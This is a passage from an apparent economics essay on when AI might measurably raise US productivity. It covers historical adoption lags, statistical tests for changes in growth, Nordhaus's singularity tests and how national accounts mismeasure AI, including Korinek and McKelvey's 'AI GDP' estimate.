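| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Around 1850 | About 80 years | Engines burned too much coal |
| Electricity, United States | First power stations, 1880s | 1920s | About 40 years | Factories needed a new layout |
| Computers, United States | Office computers, late 1970s | 1995–2005 | Just under 20 years | Computers were a small share of capital, and firms had to change how they worked |

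The wait seems to halve with each technology, which would suggest ten years for AI, but this pattern depends on the start date chosen for computers. Businesses could already buy computers in the early 1950s, and counting from then gives more than 40 years, the same as electricity. Extrapolating from a few historical points has produced bad predictions before. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount this prediction in *Making AI Inevitable* and argue that disagreements over whether AI will transform society depend heavily on assumptions about time frames and the course of history, which technical expertise cannot settle.

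Another option is to start counting when a technology became cheap and good enough for general use. For steam that was the 1840s or 1850s, and for electric factories it was about 1914–17. This shortens the wait to between 5 and 20 years, but the date is much easier to identify in hindsight.

A convenient starting point for AI is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. From there, a wait as long as the one for computers would put a large effect at around 2040, and a wait as long as electricity's in the early 2060s. If AI agents have only now become good enough for general use, the shorter count gives a date between about 2031 and 2046. Steam's 80-year wait seems a poor guide because it depended on the cost of power staying flat for a generation. The plausible range is therefore the early 2030s to the early 2060s, and the earlier half seems more likely because AI needs less new physical equipment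 where people use it.

That range applies to a technology about as important as electricity or computers. A larger effect should appear sooner. If AI will eventually add 10 percentage points to annual growth, it will add half a point when a twentieth of its effect has arrived, whereas a technology that will eventually add 1 point must reach half of its effect to add the same amount. The more growth someone expects from AI, the shorter the delay they can reasonably assume.

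### Fast adoption, slow reorganisation

In surveys of Americans, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have found that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. By December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 35.9% of American workers reported using it, according to Hazan. Steam took about 60 years to match water power. Workers already had computers and internet connections, so most could start using generative AI without waiting for their employers to build anything.

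Using a tool is much easier than reorganising a company around it. Hazan also describes a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in the year to early 2026, but more than 80% of managers reported no change in productivity over the previous three years. In a separate study by the software company Workday, checking and correcting AI's output took 37–40% of the time that AI had supposedly saved.

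Farmers in the American Wheat Belt quickly adopted tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt because early models suited only a narrow range of jobs. AI could similarly spread quickly through programming and then more slowly through other work, even if programmers reorganise their work immediately.

Rinehart proposes asking whether companies can add AI to existing processes or have to redesign them. A chatbot is easy to add, which helps explain its rapid spread and modest effect. An agent that completes whole projects is closer to the electric motor, because the company has to reorganise around it and decide which work to hand over, who checks it and who answers for mistakes. This reorganisation can lower measured productivity for a while, a pattern called the productivity J-curve.

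Rapid adoption therefore removes one part of the historical delay but leaves another mostly intact. Someone who cites AI's record-breaking spread can't also claim the full waiting time that slower technologies needed.

### Where the analogy goes wrong

The most serious problem is that steam, electricity and computers all succeeded. Airships and supersonic airliners also went years without raising national productivity, and never did. Economists rarely include them in studies of general-purpose technologies, so the usual cases show how long successful technologies took, but not how often promising ones succeed.

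"It takes time" can therefore excuse any absence of evidence. Suppose someone initially thinks AI is equally likely to be a delayed success or a disappointment. They think a delayed success would have a 95% chance of still being invisible in national totals after 4 years and a 30% chance after 20, while a disappointment would stay invisible throughout. If no effect is visible after 4 years, their probability of success should fall from 50% to 49%. If none is visible after 20, it should fall to 23%. The numbers are invented, but under any similar assumptions, the lack of a visible effect in the first few years is only weak evidence that AI will disappoint.

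AI may also differ from earlier technologies because it can do research. Rinehart borrows three types of technology from Federal Reserve economists. Light bulbs raise productivity once and then stop adding to growth, dynamos require businesses to reorganise, and microscopes make invention more productive. Generative AI seems to be both a dynamo and a microscope. Computers helped scientists too, but people still chose the questions and did most of the reasoning.

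The search for a cheaper design held steam back for decades. If AI can improve AI, it could shorten this kind of delay, but it would do less to shorten delays caused by factory construction, regulation or managers' reluctance to change. A boom concentrated in science could also take longer to show up in economic totals than one in office work. AI's ability to do research therefore makes the historical range less reliable, since the wait could be shorter or longer than the range suggests.

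### When to stop blaming delay

Anyone who explains the present quiet by delay should name dates at which they would change their mind. Choosing them takes some judgement, but the historical cases suggest these:

- **End of 2030.** Companies that had redesigned their work around AI by 2027 should produce more per hour than otherwise similar companies that had not. If they don't, slow reorganisation is probably not what is holding productivity back.
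- **End of 2035.** US labour productivity should have grown faster in 2031–35 than in 2015–19. If it hasn't, that would count heavily against the claim that rapid adoption has made the wait much shorter than it was for computers.
- **End of 2042.** At least one five-year period since 2022 should have had labour productivity growth a full percentage point above the 2015–19 average. Otherwise AI will have had longer than office computers needed and achieved less. Its defenders would have to fall back on electricity or steam, and explain what plays the part of the old factory buildings or the inefficient engines.

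Economists would reach a verdict on each date somewhat later, since they were slow to recognise even the acceleration of the 1990s. A deep recession or a war could also justify an extension, but only if countries that escaped it showed the expected gain. Someone who expects AI to add several percentage points to annual growth should treat 2035 as the final deadline.

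## Testing national data for a change in growth

A deadline such as 2035 is useful only if someone can tell by then whether productivity growth has changed. National productivity figures swing widely from quarter to quarter, and statisticians revise them for years. Under fairly generous assumptions, an analyst needs about six years of data to detect a one-percentage-point rise in annual growth, but less than a year to detect a three-point rise.

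### The latest US figures

Economists usually look at labour productivity in the nonfarm business sector, which produces about three-quarters of US GDP and excludes government, non-profits, households and farms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity in this sector rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The actual rise over the quarter was about 1.2%, which would compound to 4.9% if it continued for a year. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

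US labor productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. Growth has so far only recovered to its post-war norm after an unusually poor decade.

The first estimate for the third quarter, published on November 5, was 3.6%. Revisions of more than a percentage point are common, as the table shows. The August 2026 figures come from FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data page run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The September 2025 figures come from an earlier version of that page, and the rest come from the Bureau's own releases in January, March and November 2026.

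| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Estimate in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2024 | 2.1% (September 2025) | 3.6% |
| Q1 2025 | −1.8% (September 2025) | −0.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% (January 2026) | 4.5% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% (March 2026) | 1.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% (August 2026) | 1.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% (August 2026) | 2.1% |

An error in the Bureau's estimate of output or hours worked changes its estimate of productivity. Each September, the Bureau of Economic Analysis revises several years of national accounts. The 2026 revision changed productivity growth as far back as 2021, adding 0.2 percentage points in both 2024 (now 3.2%) and 2025 (now 2.3%). Annual averages are much more reliable than single quarters, but they are revised too.

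### How many quarters a test needs

Suppose an analyst knows the old growth rate and wants to know whether growth is now higher. The number of quarters needed is roughly:

quarters = ((1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation ÷ rise in growth)²

The standard deviation measures how much annualized quarterly growth rates vary around their average. The 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a rise. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a common rough assumption, detecting a one-point rise takes 39 quarters, or nearly ten years.

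Recent data are somewhat less noisy than that. The standard deviation is 1.6 points for the 11 quarters from the start of 2024. It is 2.3 points for the 12 quarters of 2013–15, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported them in March 2016. Pooling the two periods gives 2.0. Neither period includes a recession, when productivity figures tend to be more erratic, so 2.0 may be too low for a longer period.

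| Rise in annual growth | Quarters needed if the standard deviation is 1.6 | If it is 2.0 | If it is 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 64 | 99 | 155 |
| 1 point | 16 | 25 | 39 |
| 2 points | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 points | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The time needed to detect a rise in growth increases with the square of the noise and decreases with the square of the rise, so halving the rise quadruples the time. The tests are therefore good at detecting a broad transition but poor at detecting an ordinary boom.

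Even these detection times are optimistic, because nobody knows the old growth rate exactly. If the analyst estimates it from the 48 quarters of the 2007–19 cycle, the error in that estimate adds to the error in the new average. With a standard deviation of 2.0, a one-point rise then takes 51 quarters to detect instead of 25, while a three-point rise still takes three quarters.

From the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026, quarterly growth rates average 2.6%, compared with 1.5% in 2007–19. If the underlying trend were still 1.5%, an average this high would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 5% after allowing for uncertainty about the old rate. If the true norm is the post-war average of 2.2%, the chance is 26% and the recent figures need no special explanation.

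The evidence for a change is stronger if the period starts in 2023. Using the January 2026 figures for 2023, growth averages 2.8%, and the probability of getting this by chance falls to about 1%. But productivity had fallen by 1.5% in 2022, so some of the growth in 2023 was probably a rebound. Generative AI was also barely in use at the start of 2023. Both facts make AI a less likely cause of an acceleration measured from that year.

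### When nobody knows the date

As that comparison illustrates, an analyst who chooses the date of a change after looking at the data will find spurious breaks too often. The standard test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, is for a date known in advance. It splits the data at that date and checks whether separate averages fit much better than a single one. A stricter version calculates the statistic at every plausible date and uses the largest value. The econometrician Donald Andrews found that this value must be at least about 8.7 to count as evidence of a change in a single average, compared with 3.8 for the Chow test. Splitting the data at 2023 gives about 5, which is enough for the Chow test but not for the stricter one.

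The stricter version is also poorly suited to detecting a recent change, such as one caused by AI. It normally doesn't look for breaks in the first and last 15% of the data, because an average based on a few quarters is too unreliable. In data going back to 1947, the last 15% is 12 years, so the test can't detect any break after about 2014. Starting the data in 2007 shortens this period to just under three years, but leaves less history to compare with.

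Regime-switching models, which the economist James Hamilton popularised in 1989, avoid this by giving up on a yes-or-no answer. They assume that the economy moves between a slow and a fast state, and each new quarter changes the probability that it is in the fast one. Suppose growth averages 1.5% in the slow state and 3% in the fast one, with a standard deviation of 2.0 in both. A quarter of growth at rate *x* then multiplies the odds of the fast state by:

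exp(1.5 × (*x* − 2.25) ÷ 4)

Growth of 2.25%, halfway between the two states, leaves the odds of the fast state unchanged. The third quarter's 4.9% multiplies them by 2.7. Together, the 11 quarters since the start of 2024 multiply them by 4.1, if the economy stayed in one state throughout. Someone who began with a 50% probability of the fast state should now be at 80%, and someone who began at 10% should be at 31%. The earlier estimate of 3.6% for the third quarter would have put the first person at 71%, so a single revision added nine percentage points.

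The calculation gives a much clearer result for a broad transition. If the alternative to 1.5% growth is 5% growth, the same 11 quarters favour 1.5% by about 570 to 1. If a transition began only recently, the latest four quarters are the relevant ones, and they still provide substantial evidence for 1.5%, at about 20 to 1.

### Recognising the acceleration of the 1990s

US productivity growth rose around 1995, but forecasters took years to accept this. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2007) examines the long-run forecasts that economists made in the 1970s and 1990s, and finds that forecasters raised theirs substantially only towards the end of the 1990s. By the formula above, a rise in growth from 1.4% to 2.7% should take 15 quarters to detect, so a delay of about four years was reasonable.

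Edge, Laubach and Williams found that a simple learning rule describes the forecasts very well:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest growth − old estimate)

The gain is the fraction of each surprise that the forecaster treats as permanent. A low gain prevents overreaction to noise but slows learning. With a gain of 3% a quarter, a forecaster would need almost six years to recognise half of a permanent change.

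Kahn and Rich (2007), in *Tracking the New Economy*, got a faster answer by fitting a regime-switching model to productivity, wages and consumption together. Growth theory implies that the three should share a long-run trend, since households that expect to be richer spend more and employers eventually pay more productive workers more. They found that productivity figures alone gave insufficient evidence of a change, but that the combined model would have detected the 1990s acceleration within two years.

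The method might work less well for AI. If wages lag behind productivity, as in Engels' pause, the weak wages will count in the model as evidence against a change in trend. A similar gap is visible in 2026. Productivity rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter, while hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices rose by only 0.7%. Consumption is perhaps a better second indicator, although it could also mislead if most of the gains went to a few shareholders.

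### Is AI responsible?

A faster trend would not by itself show that AI caused it, though in March 2026 several prominent economists thought AI had. Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a regularly updated review of the evidence, originally said that the gains found in workplace experiments were not yet showing up in national statistics. Imas changed this view after new data brought a large upward revision. Jason Furman, who had been sceptical, also came to agree with Erik Brynjolfsson that AI was now contributing.

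Furman pointed to productivity growth of 2.8% over one year, 2.5% a year over two years and 2.2% a year over six. The one-year figure had fallen to 2.5% by March 24 and is now 2.4%, while the two-year figure is still 2.5%. Brynjolfsson's case depended more on the final quarter of 2025, when GDP appeared to be growing at a 3.7% rate even though employers had added fewer jobs than previously thought. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now estimates that nonfarm business output grew at a rate of 1.0% in that quarter. Brynjolfsson also put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, but the current estimate is 2.3%.

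By contrast, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they think large and lasting productivity effects are likely. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs had also found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between the two, despite productivity gains of around 30% in two particular uses.

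Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, before the annual revision in September and the strong third quarter. Neither weakens their argument much, because the timing of productivity growth still fits AI poorly. Growth slowed while AI use increased enormously. Measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter, productivity rose by 3.5% in 2023, 2.6% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. It rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The revision added as much to 2024 as to 2025.

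This does not rule out a contribution from AI. The rebound from 2022 could have faded just as AI's effect grew, leaving the total roughly steady. Direct estimates of AI's contribution, which Imas summarises, differ enough to support almost any view:

- The Penn Wharton Budget Model put it at about 0.01 percentage points of total factor productivity growth in 2025.
- The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis calculated that generative AI may have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% in total since ChatGPT's release, or around 0.4 points a year.
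- A survey of nearly 750 financial executives implied gains in 2025 of about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

Growth in 2025 was 0.8 points above the 2007–19 rate, so AI could explain almost none of the excess or at least half of it. The St. Louis estimate relies on workers' own reports of the time they saved, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Their tools were much weaker than those of late 2026, but the study is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

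Carollo and colleagues make the stronger case about when the acceleration began, which was too early for AI to have caused it. AI could still plausibly have added a few tenths of a point to growth in 2025 and 2026, but national data can't confirm or exclude an effect that small. By the formula above, detecting even a half-point effect would take about 25 years.

### Nordhaus's model of an economic singularity

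The tests so far look for any change in growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was heading for a particular change, in which computers and AI make growth accelerate without limit. He built a growth model of this process and worked out what the national accounts should look like as it approached.

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but economic growth did not take off, so better computers alone are not enough to cause it. In a 2017 revision, Nordhaus explains that the economy "does not run on bits alone" because people can't eat software, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect of better computers on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and these other inputs.

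A change in growth can come from the demand side or the supply side. On the demand side, if consumers spend a growing share of their money on products that improve quickly, overall growth would rise towards the growth rate of the information sector, but not above it. If they spend a shrinking share, the Baumol effect would slow growth.

Unlimited acceleration can come only from the supply side, when businesses replace people with machines. In a simple version of the model with two inputs, each paid according to what it adds to output, income divides between them as follows:

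capital's share ÷ labour's share = constant × (capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so capital's share shrinks as machines accumulate. If σ is above 1, the share grows until nearly all income comes from machines, and output then grows about as fast as the stock of machines. That output pays for more machines, which are also getting cheaper, so the stock grows faster still.

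The early stages can be slow. Suppose σ is 1.25, capital earns a third of income, and capital per worker grows by 10% a year. Capital's share then takes 73 years to reach two-thirds, while growth in output per worker doubles from about 3.3% to 6.7% a year. If capital per worker grew by 50% a year, capital's share would reach two-thirds in 17 years.

### Rerunning the tests

Nordhaus derived seven tests from the model. In 2015 five were negative and two were positive: capital's share of income was rising, and so was the share of information capital (computers, software and communications equipment) in the total capital stock. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

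In the demand-side test, for example, Nordhaus compared changes in price with changes in spending across 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. The prediction would have passed if spending had moved towards the categories that were getting cheaper, but it generally moved away from them.

Current data allow at least a partial update of the main predictions.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Reading in late 2026 | Result |
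| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending shifts towards products that improve fastest | Computers' share of business income is 3.0%, down from 4.3% in the dot-com boom | Negative |
| Productivity growth keeps accelerating | 3.2% in 2024, 2.3% in 2025, 2.4% in the year to Q3 2026 | Negative |
| Wages rise quickly because each worker has more machines | Real hourly pay up 0.7% in a year | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Record high of 47.3%, counting all income that does not go to labour | Positive |
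| Information capital makes up more of the capital stock | Data-centre investment has climbed sharply | Probably positive |

The first row uses the Jones and Tonetti estimate of what computers earn, which is an imperfect substitute for data on consumer spending.

Capital's share of income is the most striking measure. The Bureau's indexes of labour costs and prices imply that workers received about 54.7% of nonfarm business output at the start of 2025. Their share fell to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, which Quartz (2026) reported as the lowest figure since records began in 1947, and to 52.7% by the third quarter. At that pace of roughly two points in a year and a half, capital's share would take about 25 years to reach 80%.

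The recent drop in labour's share is a poor basis for extrapolation. The share had been drifting down since around 2000, long before generative AI. The non-labour share also includes depreciation, rent, interest and some taxes, so it is not purely a return on machines. Inflation probably explains part of the recent drop, since the prices of business output rose at an annual rate of 7.0% in the second quarter of 2026 and wages did not keep up.

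AI may have contributed to those price rises, since Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips and other components. But a chip maker profiting from a shortage is nearly the opposite of what happens in Nordhaus's model, where capital's share of income rises because machines become so cheap and plentiful that they replace people. An analyst using this test should therefore check whether the rise in capital's share lasts after chip prices fall, and whether it also appears in industries that use AI.

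The test of information capital has a similar weakness. Higher chip prices raise the dollar value of computers and their share of the capital stock, even if businesses install no more of them. The best check would use the Bureau of Economic Analysis's annual fixed-asset tables, which give both values and quantities. Computers have also earned a falling share of income, and if that continued, a rising share of the capital stock would mean little.

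The score has changed little since 2015. The same two tests are positive, one of them more strongly than before, but partly for reasons the test was not meant to detect. Growth and wages, which should respond if machines were replacing people on a large scale, still look ordinary.

### How much warning the tests would give

Nordhaus expected signs of this kind to give enough warning before growth exploded, which seems right for a change that spreads through the whole economy. Suppose trend growth began to rise by one percentage point every year. With a standard deviation of 2.0, a test that counted from the start of the rise would probably detect it after 11 quarters, when growth was still less than three points above normal. Governments would then have a few years to respond before growth reached 10%.

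Income shares could provide more warning, depending on the elasticity σ. Suppose AI capital earns a tenth of all income and grows 50% a year faster than everything else. Its share of income would reach half in 27 years if σ is 1.25, 11 years if σ is 2, and 7 years if σ is 5.

The weak point in Nordhaus's approach is that it treats the elasticity as fixed and infers it from past data. Those data describe how easily businesses could replace people with the machines they had at the time. An AI system that learned to do a large class of new tasks would change the elasticity, so decades of reassuring income shares would be little help in predicting what happened next. Jones and Tonetti's simulations raise the same concern, since their explosive and stagnant paths look alike for 75 years.

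These tests would miss a concentrated transition almost entirely. If an industry that makes up 1% of the economy improves by 50% a year, it adds 0.4 percentage points to growth, and a test would need 155 quarters, or almost 39 years, to detect that. A change inside an AI laboratory might not affect national income shares until the laboratory sold or used what it had built, so the warning that Nordhaus expects would begin only when the effects started to spread.

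## Correcting the accounts for what they leave out

The tests for faster growth use official figures without correcting for the effects of AI that those figures leave out. Some of these omissions lower measured growth, some only hide AI's contribution to it, and a few raise it. An omission can hide an acceleration only if it grows over time. If statisticians had understated growth by half a point every year since 1990, recent figures would still be comparable with older ones.

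### No category for AI

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, divides production into thousands of products. Its economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak point out in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the tables list three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but no product that consists only of AI. AI chips fall under manufacturing, and AI services fall under software, data processing or professional services. This makes AI's contribution to GDP hard to separate out, though it does not distort GDP itself, because every sale still counts somewhere.

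Much AI is also used to make other products. In one example, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and then sells a program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 is value added by the AI provider and $75 by the software company. Adding the $25 licence to the $100 would count it twice. GDP is therefore correct, but the total doesn't show that AI helped.

The accounts treat similar AI differently depending on how a business obtains it. If a telephone company pays $100 for a custom AI program, the $100 counts as investment and so adds to GDP. If it rents the same capability by the month, the rent is an intermediate input and reaches GDP only through the price of phone service. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) lists the way cloud services blur this distinction among the main sources of error in measuring AI. A shift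 from buying to renting tends to lower measured investment, though the provider's own spending on software and servers makes up part of the difference.

Because the accounts have no category for AI, economists have to estimate its effects indirectly. Highfill and Samuels's *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* linked AI to higher productivity, but the result weakened when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread. Their follow-up, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), found that greater use of AI is associated with lower prices for buyers, partly because of lower spending on labour and materials. Ordinary price indexes can detect that kind of gain.

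### Price indexes that miss improvements

A deflator that misses improvements in a product understates the growth of the industry that makes it, but if the product is an intermediate input, the error mostly cancels out of GDP. Suppose the $25 code generator becomes twice as good. A deflator that captured the improvement would double the AI provider's real output, but it would also double the software company's real inputs, leaving GDP unchanged. GDP is wrong only if final products, such as the $100 program, have improved in ways their own price indexes miss.

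This seems to be happening in consumer software. The official price index for "computer software and accessories" fell by about 5% a year for 25 years, then rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026. Federal Reserve economists Barbarino, Diercks and Miran investigated the jump in *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (2026). The index follows the prices of identical items and makes no explicit adjustment for quality, so if a spreadsheet program costs more because it now includes an AI assistant, the increase can count as inflation. The index also covers flash drives, which became much more expensive as data centres bought up memory chips, even though the category of consumer spending it is used to deflate does not include them.

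Removing the flash drives and similar items lowers the 73% figure to 52%. To estimate the change in quality, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive versions of three families of leading AI models and found an average improvement of 39.4% across 117 benchmark comparisons. If a quarter of that improvement carried over to consumer software, its quality-adjusted price rose at an annual rate of 22%, or about 1% if half carried over.

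Nobody knows the right fraction, and someone who uses a spreadsheet for household bills gains little from better scores in advanced mathematics. With the one-quarter adjustment, core consumer inflation for those four months would have been about 0.4 percentage points lower, and GDP growth perhaps a quarter of a point higher at an annual rate. Consumer software is an unusually bad case, because the BEA does adjust its price index for packaged software that businesses buy.

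### Free services

*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites figures of 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users in May 2025. About 96% of users therefore paid nothing, and household consumption in the national accounts does not explicitly count the service they received.

GDP understates how much these people benefit because it measures production. When an employee uses a free chatbot at work, any extra output still appears in the employer's sales. But free AI can also reduce GDP. Someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $200 is better off, but the lawyer's sales fall by $200. Coyle and Poquiz warn that such savings could slow measured growth while people's lives improve.

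Statisticians could value the free service at the price of the paid one, but most free users have chosen not to pay that price, so the estimate would be too high. They could also run experiments in which they ask people to choose between the service and a sum of money. Either method is useful for estimating living standards, but adding the result to GDP would make it harder to compare with past figures, which leave out the value of free search engines and social media.

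The accounts also omit some of AI's costs. Brookings' *Counting AI* cites, for example, greater exposure to cyberattacks and the lost value of creative work that developers use for training. A measure of welfare that added the value of free chatbots would have to subtract these costs.

### Imported chips

When an American company buys an imported server for $1 million, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. GDP subtracts imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. This is correct, because workers in another country made the server, but it means that GDP alone understates the scale of the AI build-out, as Axios' *AI's hidden boost* explains. Crediting all AI investment to US growth, however, would overstate AI's contribution.

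In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which depends less on imports. Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, include construction and still find that the net contribution varied considerably from quarter to quarter in 2025 and early 2026. An analyst should use a net figure that includes construction and average it over at least a year.

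A business in one country may use an AI model that runs on servers in another, and trade statistics are too coarse to trace this. The resulting error could go in either direction for a given country. It matters most for governments that want to know how much they depend on foreign computing.

### The productivity J-curve

When a company reorganises around AI, it creates a lasting asset, which economists call intangible capital, but national accounts mostly treat the spending as a running cost. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how this distorts measured productivity. At first, measured productivity is too low because some employees are building capital that nobody counts. Later it grows too quickly because the uncounted capital helps to produce goods that statisticians do count.

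Suppose a company has 100 employees who all work the same hours, and the reorganisation is worth exactly what it costs.

| Year | What the employees do | Measured output | Output including the reorganisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All 100 make goods | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 make goods and 10 reorganise the company | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | All 100 make goods with the new system | 110 | 110 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year and rises by 22% in the third, while actual productivity stays flat and then rises by 10%. An observer who knew only the official figures would be too pessimistic in the second year and too optimistic in the third.

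Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangible capital connected with computers and software would raise the level of US total factor productivity in 2017 by 15.9%. That gap built up over decades, so its average effect on annual growth was a few tenths of a percentage point.

AI could have a faster effect, but a limited one. To hide one point of growth every year, uncounted investment would have to rise by about 1% of GDP each year. After three years, American companies would be spending roughly $900 billion a year more on reorganisation than before, or 3% of GDP. Brookings cites an estimate of about $800 billion for all uncounted business spending on intangibles in 2003, around 7% of GDP at the time. Adding another 3% would be a huge increase, especially since Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Hidden growth of a few tenths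 of a point a year is much more plausible for 2025 and 2026.

### From electricity to "AI GDP"

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) proposes a far larger correction. Anton Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic has an interest in whether people see AI as important. However, Korinek did this research in posts at the Peterson Institute for International Economics and the University of Virginia.

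The method starts with projections of the electricity that US data centres use for AI. It converts that electricity into hours of chip use, based on the mix of chips and the power each type draws, then multiplies those hours by the hourly rental price of each type. For example, if a chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, a million kilowatt-hours will run it for about 670,000 hours. At $2.30 an hour, that computing is worth about $1.5 million. The method counts chips that a company owns as if it had rented them.

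| Year | Spending on AI computing | Capacity, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $37 billion | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 3.4 million |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 10.7 million |

Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of this computing goes to inference, which means running finished models for users, and half to training and research. To adjust inference for quality, they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. At each level of benchmark performance, they follow the price of the cheapest model. The price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, which cancels part of the gain:

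output per dollar = 35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 16 times as much

This is a price fall of about 94% a year. In 2024, spending was also 2.45 times as high as the year before:

inference output = 2.45 × 16 ≈ 39 times as much

An increase to 39 times the previous level is growth of about 3,800%. Training output rose to about nine times its previous level, or by about 800%, because computing capacity roughly tripled and better algorithms made each unit almost three times as effective. The average of the two growth rates is about 2,300%. A Fisher index would give about 1,750% because it puts less weight on the faster-growing half.

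To calculate "AI GDP", Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI laboratories and data centres are on an island that buys its electricity and labour from the human economy. In 2025 the island trained models worth $110 billion and sold AI services worth an estimated $164 billion (the cost of inference plus a 50% markup). Subtracting $23 billion for electricity and labour leaves an AI GDP of about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. AI GDP grew by about 145% a year in current dollars and about 2,600% after adjusting for quality. As an upper bound, they calculate that US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the improvement in quality had passed into final products.

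### Do benchmarks measure value?

An extra 4 points would make an ordinary year look like the start of a broad transition, so the assumptions behind the bound deserve a close look. The most doubtful is that a model's value to its users rises in proportion to its benchmark score.

At 2023 prices, the AI GDP of 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about as much as the whole US economy produces. Customers use most of that AI only because it has become so cheap, so much of it must be worth little to them. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) similarly argues that extra speed and power may be valuable up to a point and add much less after that. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge the problem and note that people often use overpowered models for simple tasks. The deflator follows the cheapest model at each level, so a customer who always pays for the newest model does not get a 94%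 price cut each year.

Haskel (2026), summarising joint research with Bontadini and Corrado, reports that the quality-adjusted price of AI services is falling by about 30%. This figure covers hardware, software and data, so the comparison isn't like-for-like, but it illustrates how much the choice of deflator matters.

Hulten's rule gives a rough estimate of each deflator's effect on GDP. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI services averages about 0.4% of US GDP over 2024 and 2025. The last column of the table is that share multiplied by the logarithm of the increase in output per dollar. The middle row is a compromise that assumes a dollar buys four times as much each year instead of 16 times.

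| Annual fall in quality-adjusted price | Inference output in 2025, compared with 2024 | Most it could add to 2025 GDP growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% (Haskel) | 3.5 times | 0.1 points |
| 75% | 10 times | 0.5 points |
| 94% (Korinek and McKelvey) | 39 times | 1.1 points |

Even their own deflator gives about 1 point here instead of 4 when prices are updated often enough within the year. An annual Fisher index gives about 4 because it values part of the year's growth at the previous year's much higher prices. All the figures in the last column also assume that the price indexes for final products miss the whole improvement. But if a company uses AI to make the same goods with fewer workers, official productivity figures already include the gain.

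The assumption of an even split between inference and training matters less. Average growth in AI output would be about 1,700% if inference took 30% of computing and about 2,900% if it took 70%. A change in the split during the year would matter more. If inference's share rose from 40% to 60% within a year, inference output would rise about 58-fold instead of 39-fold, while training output would end the year a third lower than it would with a constant split.

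The spending figures are also uncertain because they rely on projections of electricity demand made in 2024. A separate worldwide estimate, based on chip sales, shows spending growing by 291% in 2024, twice the US growth rate, though the two estimates are much closer for 2025. Korinek and McKelvey also have little information on profit margins. If developers are accepting thinner margins to win customers, some of the apparent improvement in efficiency comes from discounted prices.

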